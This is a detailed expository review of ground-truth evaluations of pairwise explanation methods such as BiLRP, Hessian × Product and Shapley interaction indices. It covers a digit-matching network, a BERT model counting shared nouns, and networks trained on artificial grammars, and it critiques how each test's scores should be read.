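With 6 matches among 36 pairs, the floor is 0.41, so an ACS of 0.5 would be weak. If only one pair in a hundred matched, the floor would be 0.1 and the same score would be quite respectable. An ACS therefore means little unless one knows the task's floor.

### The four scores

Two random digits match one time in ten, so on average 3.6 of the 36 pairs match. Allowing for variation between sequence pairs, a uniform table scores about 0.31. Eberle and colleagues compared BiLRP with three simpler methods.

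| Method | Score for a pair of input numbers | ACS |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $(x_i x'_{i'})^2$ | 0.31 |
| Curvature | $([\nabla^2 y]_{ii'})^2$ | 0.30 |
| H×P | $x_i x'_{i'}\,[\nabla^2 y]_{ii'}$ | 0.77 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.09 | propagation rule | 0.89 |

Saliency and curvature both score at the floor. This is expected for saliency, because its formula uses only the inputs and not the network. Summed over a pair of digits, it equals the product of the squared lengths of their two lists, which doesn't depend on whether the digits match. Curvature uses the network but leaves out the input values, so it measures how strongly two input numbers could interact, whether or not they are present.

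H×P multiplies the same two factors without squaring them, and the score jumps to 0.77. Its tables look roughly right but contain some spurious negative cells, which BiLRP reduces considerably. Squaring the cosine gives the share of a table's squared values that the true pattern can account for. That share is 59% for a table that scores 0.77 and 79% for one that scores 0.89, compared with about 10% at the floor.

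### Choosing γ with the answer key

Unlike H×P, BiLRP has a parameter to tune, γ. Eberle and colleagues plotted the ACS for values of γ between 0 and 1 and found that the best value is small but not zero. BiLRP's score of 0.89 is for γ = 0.09. They used the same ground truth to search for a good γ and to evaluate BiLRP, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.89 is between an untuned method and a tuned one.

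Ordinary overfitting is probably a minor part of the problem. A single number tuned on the average over many random sequences can't adapt much to their quirks, so new sequences would presumably give nearly the same result. A new network might need a different γ, because the best value depends on how positive and negative contributions cancel inside the network, which can change with the architecture, the task or even the random starting weights. Someone explaining a real similarity model also has no ground truth for finding its best γ.

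Eberle and colleagues used values of γ other than 0.09 in their own applications. For an image network, they set γ to 0.5 in the early layers and lowered it to 0.25, 0.1 and finally 0 in later ones. For a network that compares scanned pages of historical astronomical tables, they used 0.5 in every convolution layer. Their pictures of the image network's explanations show that low values gave noisy explanations with many negative scores, while high values gave less selective ones with mostly positive scores. They judged intermediate values best, but without ground truth for the images, this comes close to judging how plausible the explanations look.

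The digit test is decent evidence that a little damping can help in a ReLU network, but it hardly supports any particular setting in another network. It would be cleaner to choose γ on one planted rule and then report the ACS for a new network trained on a different rule.

### From the rule's pairs to the network's

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that none of the tests of explanation methods they could think of could separate the effects of altered inputs, a faulty model and a faulty method. The digit task largely avoids this problem, because nobody alters the inputs and the model makes almost no mistakes. If the explanation is wrong, the method seems to be the only remaining cause.

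The argument for that conclusion runs as follows.

1. We know which pairs produce the rule's score.
2. The network is an exact functional copy of the rule, meaning that it gives the same score for every input.
3. Functional copies should have the same explanation.
4. So the network's explanation should show the rule's pairs.

The claim about the rule's pairs is nearly beyond dispute, though it depends on a choice of zero. The true table scores a match as 1 and a non-match as 0. If pairs were instead scored relative to random digits, which match a tenth of the time, a match would score 0.9 and a non-match −0.1. With six matches, the cosine between the two tables is 0.97, so a method that used this other zero would lose only 0.03, which is too little to account for BiLRP's shortfall of 0.11.

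Much more depends on the idea that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should get the same explanation, which Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. They argue that crediting inputs for an output concerns only the inputs and outputs, not how the network computes one from the other. They add that training can reach different weights that compute the same function, perhaps only because of different starting points, and that an explanation should not depend on which weights it reaches. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies the requirement to pairs of features and warns that scores that violate it may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

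This is convincing if faithfulness is about how the model behaves, but much less so if it is about how the model computes its output. Two networks can compute the same count in different ways, so under the second definition, the rule does not provide ground truth for the network.

### Where layer-wise methods part from the function

H×P and integrated Jacobians automatically satisfy implementation invariance because they use only derivatives of the whole encoder. BiLRP does not automatically satisfy it, because it is based on LRP, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) characterises by a conservation rule that distributes relevance through the network's computation graph. The same function can have many such graphs.

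BiLRP can give different shares for two encoders that produce the same output. For the tiny encoder from earlier, with the single output 3x₁ − x₂, BiLRP with γ = 1 gave the two inputs in (1, 1) shares of 2.4 and −0.4. A second encoder first computes two hidden values, x₁ + x₂ and x₂, and then outputs three times the first minus four times the second. Its output matches the first encoder's for all nonnegative inputs. H×P gives shares of 3 and −1 for both encoders. For the second encoder, BiLRP assigns shares of 3 and −1 to the hidden values and splits the 3 evenly between x₁ and x₂, so the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. The second input now appears to raise the embedding instead of lowering it. At γ = 0.09 the change is smaller, from 2.88 and −0.88 to 2.57 and −0.57.

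Larger networks can have the same problem. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) constructs an extreme case using a version of LRP that passes relevance only through positive contributions, as BiLRP's rule does when γ is very large. The paper adds a layer to an image network, with extra contributions that cancel out in the next layer. The network still computes the same function, but nearly all the relevance moves to parts of the image that have no connection to the output. You et al. trained small attention networks on handwritten digits and found that a newer LRP rule gave different scores depending on the order of the matrix multiplications, which doesn't affect the output.

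BiLRP has the best score, but it is also the method that can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function on every input. The effect may well be small here, because nobody built the digit network to fool BiLRP.

### The space between the digits

The digit network can't match the rule everywhere in its 60-dimensional input space, because the rule is defined only at the million isolated points that represent digit sequences. An input halfway between the encodings of 3 and 7, for example, doesn't represent a digit. But derivatives depend on the network's output at these in-between inputs.

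Suppose x is 1 if a digit is present and 0 if it is absent. One encoder outputs x, and another outputs 2x − 1 with negative results set to zero. Both give 0 for an absent digit and 1 for a present one, but their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and 2. So for two texts that both contain the digit, H×P scores the match as 1 with the first encoder and 4 with the second. In a network without biases, the scores would have to add up to the right total, but they could still be divided among the digits in different ways.

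Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved more generally, in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, that two classifiers can agree on all the data while their gradient or LRP explanations differ almost arbitrarily.

In the digit task, this complicates the comparison between H×P and BiLRP, as a version with two symbols shows. The symbol A has the list (2, 1), B has the list (1, 2), and both sequences are AB. The true table is diagonal. At each position, a network can take two thirds of the first number minus one third of the second, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Adding these values over the sequence counts the As, and swapping the weights counts the Bs. The two counts form a sequence's embedding, and the dot product of the two embeddings is the number of matches.

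| Method | Cell for a match | Cell for a non-match | Cosine with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H×P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BiLRP, γ = 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| BiLRP, γ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.88 |

In this network the negative weights remove the overlap between A and B, so damping them puts some of the overlap back into the explanation. The same construction works for ten digits as long as no digit's list is a weighted sum of the others, and the network of Eberle and colleagues is more than large enough for it. H×P would then have an ACS of 1, which no value of γ could exceed.

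So the methods can rank in opposite order on two equally exact copies of the rule. The network that Eberle and colleagues trained evidently didn't learn this solution, or H×P would have scored far more than 0.77. The missing 0.23 could be noise that a good explanation should filter out, or it could correctly reflect the network's messy derivatives. If the aim is to explain behaviour on actual digits, the noise reading is the natural one and BiLRP deserves its better score. But the test can't show which reading is right for describing the trained network itself.

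### How a wrong table could pass

Given these objections, a high score is more informative here than a low one. A low score could mean that the method is poor, but a faithful table could also score low, for example if the network reaches the right counts by an unusual route or if its derivatives are erratic between the digits. A high score is much harder to explain if the table is unfaithful. The true cells change with every pair of sequences, and tables of random positive and negative numbers would have an average cosine of about zero. To average 0.89 over many examples, a method has to pick up something that varies with the matches, and the obvious candidate is the network's own comparison of digits.

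However, a method could score well on this task without explaining the network, because the relevant pairs are the identical ones. A method that ignored the network and put a 1 wherever the two input lists were equal would have an ACS of 1, even on a network with random weights. BiLRP's scores depend on the weights throughout, but a preference for identical inputs could still raise its ACS. Running BiLRP on an untrained network would show how much of the 0.89 comes from training.

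Another remedy is a rule that lets different digits match, such as when both are odd or both are even. On average, half of the 36 pairs then match, so a uniform table scores about 0.71 and a method that only detects identical digits scores about 0.45. A high ACS on this task would be hard to get without following what the network had learnt.

Even then, the rule would be unusually easy to explain with a table of pairs, because its score is a plain sum over pairs of digits and the table can represent it completely. Language is often harder to capture this way, as the earlier case of "not good" shows. The digit network is also small and has no attention layers. For their noun-counting task, Vasileiou and Eberle moved to sentences and a Transformer.

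## Noun matching: ground truth in a fine-tuned language model

Vasileiou and Eberle kept the task of counting matches but used nouns instead of digits. Their model takes two English sentences and outputs how many nouns they share, including proper nouns such as names. Its earlier training on large amounts of text shaped how it represents English words. This makes the test closer to how people use similarity models, but makes it harder to be sure how the model computes its answers.

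### The task and its true table

The sentences come from STSb, a benchmark drawn from image captions, news headlines and user forums. Vasileiou and Eberle set aside its human similarity ratings and used the number of shared nouns as the target. The true table has a 1 where a noun in one sentence meets the same noun in the other, and a 0 everywhere else. For the invented sentences "A man plays a guitar" and "The man holds a guitar", it looks like this:

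| | the | man | holds | a | guitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| plays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct output is 2. The articles get zeros even though both sentences contain "a". Nouns match only if they are identical tokens, so changing "guitar" to "instrument" in one sentence would remove that match.

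The encoder is BERT-base with a pooling step that works like a small attention layer. This step computes a weight for each token and combines the last-layer vectors in proportion to the weights, so the model can leave a word out by giving it a weight near zero. Fine-tuning reduced the squared difference between the predicted and true counts. Afterwards, Spearman's rank correlation between them was 0.94 on the training pairs and 0.89 on the test pairs, with mean squared errors of 0.21 and 0.87.

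### What the three methods show

Vasileiou and Eberle compared BiLRP with H×P and with products of token embeddings, again using the average cosine similarity (ACS) to the true table.

| Method | ACS | What its tables look like |
|---|---|---|
| BiLRP | 0.81 | Picks out the shared nouns more accurately than the others |
| Products of token embeddings | 0.67 | Large values for identical words, whatever their part of speech |
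| H×P | 0.62 | More selective for nouns, but with sizeable negative cells |

H×P came second on the digit task, but on noun matching it does worse than a method that uses no derivatives. This is consistent with its failure to conserve relevance in Transformers. Its tables are hardest to read when the sentences share many nouns.

BiLRP's lead is easier to trust here than it was with digits in one respect, because γ was zero and left nothing to tune on the true tables. The gap between 0.62 and 0.81 is evidence for the special Transformer rules.

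All three scores are far above what a uniform table would get, which is 0.28 on the guitar example and less on longer sentences with the same number of matches. A more demanding comparison is a table with a 1 for every pair of identical tokens. In the example, those are the "man" pair, the "guitar" pair and two pairs of "a", so the table's cosine with the truth is √(2/4) = 0.71. The average over STSb would be different, and Vasileiou and Eberle do not report it. But the 0.67 for embedding products could well reflect little more than repeated words, and BiLRP's 0.81 might be a smaller improvement than it looks.

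The embedding method may also have been at a disadvantage. With this kind of pooling, an exact last-layer table multiplies each dot product by the weights of both tokens. Vasileiou and Eberle say they computed their comparison directly from the token embeddings, which suggests that they left the weights out. If the fine-tuned model ignores "a" mainly by giving it a low weight, the plain dot products wouldn't reflect that. Including the weights would test more fairly how much the backward pass through the layers adds.

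ACS also can't score sentence pairs that share no nouns, because the true table is all zeros and the cosine is undefined. It therefore can't show whether a method reports matches in these pairs where there are none. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) warns in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that comparisons with ground truth depend heavily on the choice of similarity measure. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used two other measures for single tokens: the share of the top-ranked tokens that are truly relevant, and how far down the ranking one must go to find all the relevant ones. Both would be easy to apply to token pairs and would suit a reader who looks only at the largest cells.

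### From the right count to the right pairs

Vasileiou and Eberle introduce the comparison as a way to verify that the model builds its predictions from the expected pairs, then conclude that BiLRP explains the task accurately. The first claim is about the model and the second is about the method, but both rest on the ACS. We could use the ACS to evaluate the method if we already knew that the model used the shared nouns, or to evaluate the model if we already trusted the method. Without independent evidence for either claim, a high score makes both more likely, but we can't tell from a low score whether the model or the method is at fault.

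Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct answer in the data, and the features that influence the model's output, including any that the model shouldn't be using. The noun table is ground truth in the first sense, but evaluating faithfulness requires ground truth in the second.

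With the digits, the network behaved almost exactly like the rule, with a typical error of 0.03. Here the typical error on the test pairs is the square root of 0.87, or about 0.93, nearly a whole noun. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, rounding the prediction would give the right count for about 41% of the test pairs, compared with 72% of the training pairs. The true figures may be better, since a few sentence pairs with many shared nouns could account for much of the squared error. Even so, the model clearly doesn't compute the same function as the rule, so the argument that equal functions should have equal explanations doesn't apply. The mean squared error is also four times as high in testing as in training, which suggests that the model learnt some quirks of the training sentences.

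A rank correlation of 0.89 shows that the model responds to something closely related to shared nouns, but not necessarily to the nouns themselves, since two captions of the same scene also tend to share verbs, adjectives and articles. A model that ignored parts of speech and added 0.5 for every pair of identical tokens would still output the correct value of 2 for the guitar sentences, which contain four such pairs. A faithful table for this model would have 0.5 in four cells, and its cosine with the planted truth would be only 0.71. A method that showed only the two nouns would have a cosine of 1 but misrepresent the model.

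Such mismatches occur in trained networks. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on artificial pictures with relevant objects in the centre and at the edges. It reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edges. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier test that used photographs of dogs and birds. The background perfectly matched the label and was supposed to be the ground truth, but they found that a model trained on those pictures could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which networks did not necessarily use the important features of synthetic datasets, and recommends caution with such benchmarks.

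Even a model that counted nouns perfectly could depend on more than the planted pairs, because whether a word is a noun can depend on the words around it. For example, "play" is a noun in "The play ended" and a verb in "They play outside". A model has to use "the" and "they" to tell these uses apart, so a faithful explanation might well give those words some of the credit, even though the true table gives them none.

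Attention can also copy information about "guitar" into the vector of the "a" in front of it. If this happens in both sentences, the pooling step can use the match between the two articles and still produce the right count. The product of the articles' last-layer vectors would then be large, which accurately describes the last layer but counts as an error in the ACS. BiLRP and H×P trace the score back to the input, so they should assign the relevance to "guitar" if they follow the copying correctly. If they assign relevance to the articles, the cause could be a fault in the method or a real dependence on context.

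BiLRP's table has an average cosine of 0.81 with the planted table. Suppose the table that truly describes the model also has a cosine of 0.81 with the planted one. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so if the two tables deviate from the planted one in opposite directions, they are about 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of only 0.31 with each other. In principle, then, a method can have an ACS of 0.81 and still describe the model poorly. A method that far off could score well only if its errors favoured the planted pairs, for example because of a built-in preference for nouns.

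### Would BiLRP favour nouns anyway?

Suppose an explanation method gives repeated nouns twice as much relevance as other repeated words, whatever the model does. For the model that adds 0.5 for every repeated token, the method's table for the guitar sentences has 1 for "man", 1 for "guitar" and 0.5 in each of the two article cells. This biased table has a cosine of 0.89 with the planted truth, higher than the faithful table's 0.71.

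Vasileiou and Eberle's other results support this worry. They applied BiLRP to the 1,379 STSb test pairs with three models that had not learnt to count nouns, and added up the relevance for each combination of parts of speech. Noun–noun pairs were among the most relevant for SBERT and for BERT with its summary token as the embedding. For BERT with average pooling, they ranked second, behind pairs of the separator token that BERT puts at the end of a text.

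These totals may be high because nouns are common, so their cells add up even if each one is small. When Vasileiou and Eberle averaged over occurrences instead, rare combinations such as "yes–yes" and "no–no" stood out more. Nouns also carry much of a sentence's content, and a similarity model may in fact rely on them. But if BiLRP already gives nouns a lot of relevance before the model is fine-tuned to count them, some of the 0.81 may be unrelated to what fine-tuning changed.

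Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences in data with nothing to learn. One of their datasets consists of random 20-token sequences of "table", "the" and full stops, with random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on it ten times each, and both performed at chance. They then recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked highest. Because the data contains no useful signal, the top token should be spread evenly over the three token types and the 20 positions. They measured how far the results departed from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

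| Average over six methods | BERT | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for certain words | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Preference for certain positions | 0.21 | 0.15 |

For Gradient × Input, the single-token relative of H×P, the word preference was 0.02 on BERT and 0.16 on ModernBERT. These small preferences are mildly reassuring, since the noun task uses the same type of encoder. But Kamp and colleagues did not test LRP or any method for pairs. Their measure also does not separate the effect of the method from that of the model. A classifier fine-tuned on random labels can still respond more strongly to "table" than to "the" by accident, and an explanation that reflects this is not biased.

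The larger position preference also matters because an effect of position can be mistaken for an effect of part of speech. In BERT, the preference appeared mostly towards the end of the input, and English sentences often end in a noun, as both guitar sentences do. A method that gave extra relevance to late tokens would enlarge the guitar–guitar cell whether or not those tokens were nouns.

*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) reports that, on ordinary sentences, Gradient × Input and two versions of integrated gradients differ systematically from other methods, and from people, in how often they highlight stop words, punctuation and the most common parts of speech. If H×P and BiLRP inherit different preferences from related single-token methods, those preferences could explain part of the gap between 0.62 and 0.81. This hasn't been shown, and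 the existing scores can't rule it out.

### Swapping a noun

Vasileiou and Eberle do not report any control experiments for the noun task. The simplest control, which needs no explanation method, would be to change one matched noun in one sentence and check whether the prediction falls by one, then change other words and check whether it stays the same. The guitar sentences show how this would distinguish a model that counts shared nouns from the one that adds 0.5 for each pair of identical tokens.

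| Change to "The man holds a guitar" | Counts shared nouns | Adds 0.5 per identical pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| "guitar" becomes "violin" | 1 | 1.5 |
| "a" becomes "the" | 2 | 1 |
| "holds" becomes "plays" | 2 | 2.5 |

Both models get the original pair right, but any of the three changes distinguishes them. The real model's typical error is nearly one noun, so a single swap would be weak evidence and the experimenter would have to average over many. Even if the errors before and after a swap were unrelated, 400 swaps would give the average drop with a standard error of about 0.07, easily small enough to distinguish a drop of 1 from 0.5. The new sentences are also ordinary English, whereas deletion leaves fragments.

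Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use the same logic to construct ground truth. They alter one component of an artificial input, such as the wings in a picture of a bird, and define the component's importance as the resulting change in the model's output. Their framework covers images, tabular data and time series, but the idea would also suit noun matching. Instead of a 1 for each shared noun, the reference table could hold the measured drop in the model's output when that noun is swapped. The table would then reflect the model's behaviour even if the model had learnt the task badly, so the test would no longer count the model's mistakes against the explanation method.

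### Planting something other than nouns

Planting verbs or determiners with the same procedure would test whether BiLRP favours nouns. If it scored about as far above the floor on those tasks, with models that fit equally well, a bias towards nouns would be unlikely to explain its result. A sharp drop in its score would make the 0.81 much weaker evidence for BiLRP.

Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this control for single tokens. They took 12,000 beer reviews, gave each a random label, and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, no other word carried any information about them, so a model could beat 50% accuracy only by using the articles. Their model reached over 97%. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the model's attention weight, so attention weights were evidently a poor guide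 to what the model used. A test that planted content words might have missed this if attention falls on content words anyway.

Their design would also fix the problem of general word overlap. An experimenter could edit the sentence pairs so that the number of shared nouns was unrelated to the number of other shared words. The model could then count accurately only by treating nouns differently from other words. Bastings and colleagues went further by inserting new tokens that did not occur in the original data. An explanation method can't have an existing bias toward a token that is new to the model, so using shared invented tokens for the counting task would largely remove the concern about nouns.

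Bastings and colleagues also checked that their models used the planted tokens before grading any explanations. BERT models trained with the planted tokens reached at least 99.7% accuracy on test sets where only those tokens determined the label, while models trained on the original data alone scored 50%. The noun task has no equivalent of these checks, and its test error suggests that the current model would fail a strict one.

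Repeating the fine-tuning would also help, by showing how much the ACS varies between training runs. Vasileiou and Eberle report one ACS per method. When Zhou and colleagues planted informative articles in only the first half of each review, the share of attention on those articles averaged 15.9% over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points, although all the models had over 97% accuracy.

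### Explaining an untrained copy

Another control is to apply BiLRP to a copy of the model that has not learnt the task and compare the result with the same true tables. Akhavan Rahnama cautions that a network with randomised weights may still extract useful information from its input, so similar explanations for the two models don't always mean the method is at fault.

That caution applies especially to similarity models. An encoder with random weights still uses the same starting vector for every occurrence of a word, so identical words tend to remain more alike than different ones. A faithful table for such a model could have large values for all the repeated words, and in the guitar example that alone gives a cosine of 0.71. The useful measure is therefore how far the score rises with training, not whether the untrained copy scores near zero.

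Running BiLRP on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much of the score comes from repeated words. Running it on the original BERT, before it was fine-tuned to count nouns, would show how much comes from the model's existing emphasis on nouns. A score of 0.75 on the original BERT would mean that fine-tuning accounts for very little of the 0.81, while a score of 0.4 would mean that the explanation clearly reflects something the model learnt from the task. This is probably the easiest of the missing controls to run, since it needs no new data or further training.

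### Real sentences, simple meaning

Vasileiou and Eberle acknowledge that their experiment "does not cover the semantic complexity of real-world semantics". The sentences are real, but the rule depends only on identical nouns. It ignores synonyms and word order, so "The dog bit the man" matches "The man bit the dog" as well as it matches itself. BiLRP's success is thus evidence that it can follow exact matches through a Transformer, but it is little evidence about whether its cells are right when the similarity depends on "not", on word order or on two different words with related meanings.

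They hope the task will encourage others to collect detailed annotations of which word pairs matter in more complex language. Such annotations would cover more of what makes sentences similar, but comparing explanations with these annotations would measure plausibility, not faithfulness. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) tests token-pair scores for eight Gemma 3 language models this way. It checks how highly the scores rank pairs that people had marked, such as those in a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest.

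No later study appears to have reused the noun-counting task. The readme of Vasileiou and Eberle's code repository, *xai similarity transformers*, lists the BiLRP implementation as still to do, although the code includes the modified attention, normalization and activation layers. Running the missing controls would therefore require rebuilding part of the experiment.

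## Grammar rules and formulas as ground truth

The noun-matching model's predictions were typically off by almost one noun, so they could not show on their own that it followed the planted rule. Using a task that a small network can learn perfectly removes part of that doubt. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained networks to tell well-formed strings of symbols from corrupted ones, then checked whether explanations recovered the grammar behind the strings. Each network reads a single text, so the token pairs lie within that text rather than across two. They did not test BiLRP or integrated Jacobians, but one of the methods they tested is the single-text counterpart of H×P.

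### White, grey and black boxes

Most trained networks are black boxes: nobody knows which cues they use. White boxes (Jumelet and Zuidema say "glass boxes") are networks in which someone chose every weight by hand. Grey boxes are trained, but the experimenter controls the task so tightly that we can be fairly confident which cues they rely on. The models that Bastings and colleagues trained on planted tokens are grey boxes.

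Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built white boxes for several symbol tasks from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. In one task, the network detects whether a string contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", possibly with other letters in between. The answer for "aacb" is yes because both a's come before the b, and the c is irrelevant. Hao tested five methods that score single tokens, including Gradient × Input and LRP. All five produced some heatmaps that differed from the expected ones.

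Knowing exactly what a white-box model computes doesn't determine what the right scores are. Hao expects both a's in "aacb" to have nonzero scores. But blanking out one a leaves the other before the b, so the answer is still yes. A method that scores each a as zero for this reason fails Hao's test, even though its scores correctly predict the effect of blanking out either a alone.

### Strings with known partners

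Jumelet and Zuidema took the grey-box route. They generated well-formed strings from a grammar and made corrupted ones with minimal changes. Their main network was an LSTM with a single layer of 20 units, and Transformers gave similar results. They trained each network until it classified every string correctly, including the fifth of the data that they had held out. The grammar then supplies the true pairs. They used three artificial languages:

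- In the identity rule, the first two symbols must be the same and the rest are random. The only true pair is the first two symbols.
- Dyck-2 consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. Each opening bracket forms a true pair with the bracket that closes it.
- In the palindrome language, the second half mirrors the first but uses its own set of symbols, as in "abBA". Each symbol forms a true pair with its mirror image.

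All but one of the methods below start from the effect of replacing tokens. The four-way difference in the table is the output with both tokens, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. The same calculation isolated the cheap–budget cell earlier.

| Method | Score for a pair |
|---|---|
| Group ablation | Drop in the output after replacing both tokens |
| Archipelago | Rise in the output after putting both original tokens back into a fully replaced text |
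| Shapley interaction index | Four-way difference, averaged over every choice of which other tokens are present |
| Shapley–Taylor interaction index | The same average, with more weight on cases where few other tokens are present |
| Integrated Hessians | Interaction effect accumulated through second derivatives between the replacement input and the text |

Archipelago can also score larger sets, which it first finds by looking for tokens whose effects aren't additive. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients, a path-averaging method for single tokens, a second time to its own output. Jumelet and Zuidema also tested the squared second derivative and Hessian × Input, the counterpart of H×P, neither of which needs a replacement input.

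### Scoring the ranks

They turned each table into a single number, the Average Relative Rank (ARR). For a string of N symbols, each row of the table has N scores. The lowest has rank 0 and the highest has rank N − 1. Writing Γ_i for the row of symbol i and R(Γ_i)_j for the rank of symbol j in it,

$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{I}}\frac{R(\Gamma_i)_j}{N-1}$$

where 𝓘 is the set of true pairs. In the string `(())()`, for example, the fourth bracket closes the first. A method might produce this row for the first bracket:

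| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` | `)` |
| Score | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rank | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The partner has the second-highest score, so this row contributes 4/5 = 0.8. The ARR is the average of these contributions over rows and strings. A perfect method scores 1 and random tables score about 0.5.

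The ARR uses only ranks, so a partner that scores 0.51 when the other tokens score 0.50 counts as a perfect result. Near misses also look better on longer strings. A partner ranked second scores 0.8 in a row of six but 0.95 in a row of 20, so an ARR of 0.95 on long strings can still mean that the top cell is usually wrong.

### The replacement input changes the verdict

On the identity rule, the same method could look perfect or worse than random depending on what stood in for the removed symbols.

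| Method | Sampled well-formed strings | Sampled corrupted strings | Zero vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Group ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Shapley index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Archipelago's result makes sense for an ideal classifier that outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for the rest. Suppose the text starts with "aa" and the replacement with "bc". Putting "aa" back makes the string well-formed, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and the pair gets a score of 1. If the replacement starts with "bb", it is already well-formed, so the output stays at 1 and the pair gets a score of 0, however heavily the network relies on it.

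On Dyck-2, the Shapley index scored 0.555, barely above chance, when Jumelet and Zuidema replaced removed brackets with zero vectors. It scored a perfect 1.000 when they replaced each removed bracket with the same bracket of the other type, so that `(` became `[` and `)` became `]`. The swap works because changing both brackets of a matched pair keeps the string well-formed, as when `(())` becomes `[()]`, whereas changing only one breaks it. For an ideal classifier, averaging the four-way difference over all contexts gives partners a score of 4/3 and every other pair 1/3. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the same two values here.

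The 1/3 is correct. A string is well-formed only if all its pairs match, so whether one pair matches affects how much the others matter. The grammar therefore shows which cells should be largest in each row, but it doesn't imply that the rest should be zero.

Group ablation also has a reported ARR of 1.000 with the bracket swap, which is puzzling because the published formula should give partners the lowest scores in their rows. Swapping two partners leaves the string well-formed, so the output hardly drops, while swapping any other two brackets makes the output drop sharply. The perfect result is possible only if the ranking treated a small drop as a strong interaction, or if the code computed something other than the formula.

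The bracket swap is tailored to the task and has no obvious equivalent for English words. Without it, the Shapley index scored highest on Dyck-2, at 0.989, when replacements were drawn to fit the remaining brackets. On palindromes, it scored 0.933 with the comparable symbol swap, 1.000 with whole well-formed strings sampled as replacements, and 0.472 with zero vectors. So the best replacement input differed even between two small artificial languages.

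Hessian × Input scored 0.66 on the identity rule, 0.542 on Dyck-2 and 0.523 on palindromes. The last two scores are close to chance, which fits the weak results of H×P on noun matching. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians both reached 1.00 on the identity rule with the right samples, but their best scores were 0.717 on Dyck-2 and 0.837 on palindromes. Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that these two methods consistently fail to retrieve the correct interactions therefore holds for Dyck-2 and palindromes, but not for the identity rule.

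### What perfect accuracy leaves open

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network with perfect accuracy must rely on the grammar, because no other strategy solves the task completely. The argument is convincing for the identity rule. On Dyck-2, however, they corrupted strings by changing one bracket to one of the other three. Every such change leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could reject all the corrupted strings by counting, without checking which bracket closes which.

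The perfect scores are evidence that their network did more than count. A counting network would accept `[(])`, which has one bracket of each kind but crosses the pairs. In `(())`, it would treat the two closing brackets as interchangeable, so a faithful table would give the first bracket equal scores with both, and the ARR would fall below 1. But this argument relies on the explanation to learn about the model, when the purpose was to test the explanation. Running the network on crossed strings would show directly whether it only counts.

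### From brackets to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a BERT-type model, after fine-tuning it on CoLA, a task of judging whether English sentences are acceptable. This time they had no grammar that the model was certain to follow, so they used each sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". The ARR measures how highly each word's row ranks its parent. They kept sentences of at most 14 tokens so they could calculate the Shapley indices exactly.

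| Method | Zero vectors | Padding token | Words sampled by frequency | Words sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

The best score on CoLA is 0.757, and the replacement inputs rank differently than on Dyck-2. Zero vectors did poorly on Dyck-2 but give the highest score on CoLA for three of the four methods. With jointly sampled replacements, group ablation scored 0.938 on Dyck-2 but slightly below chance on CoLA. At least by this measure, the Dyck-2 results are a poor guide to choosing a replacement input for RoBERTa.

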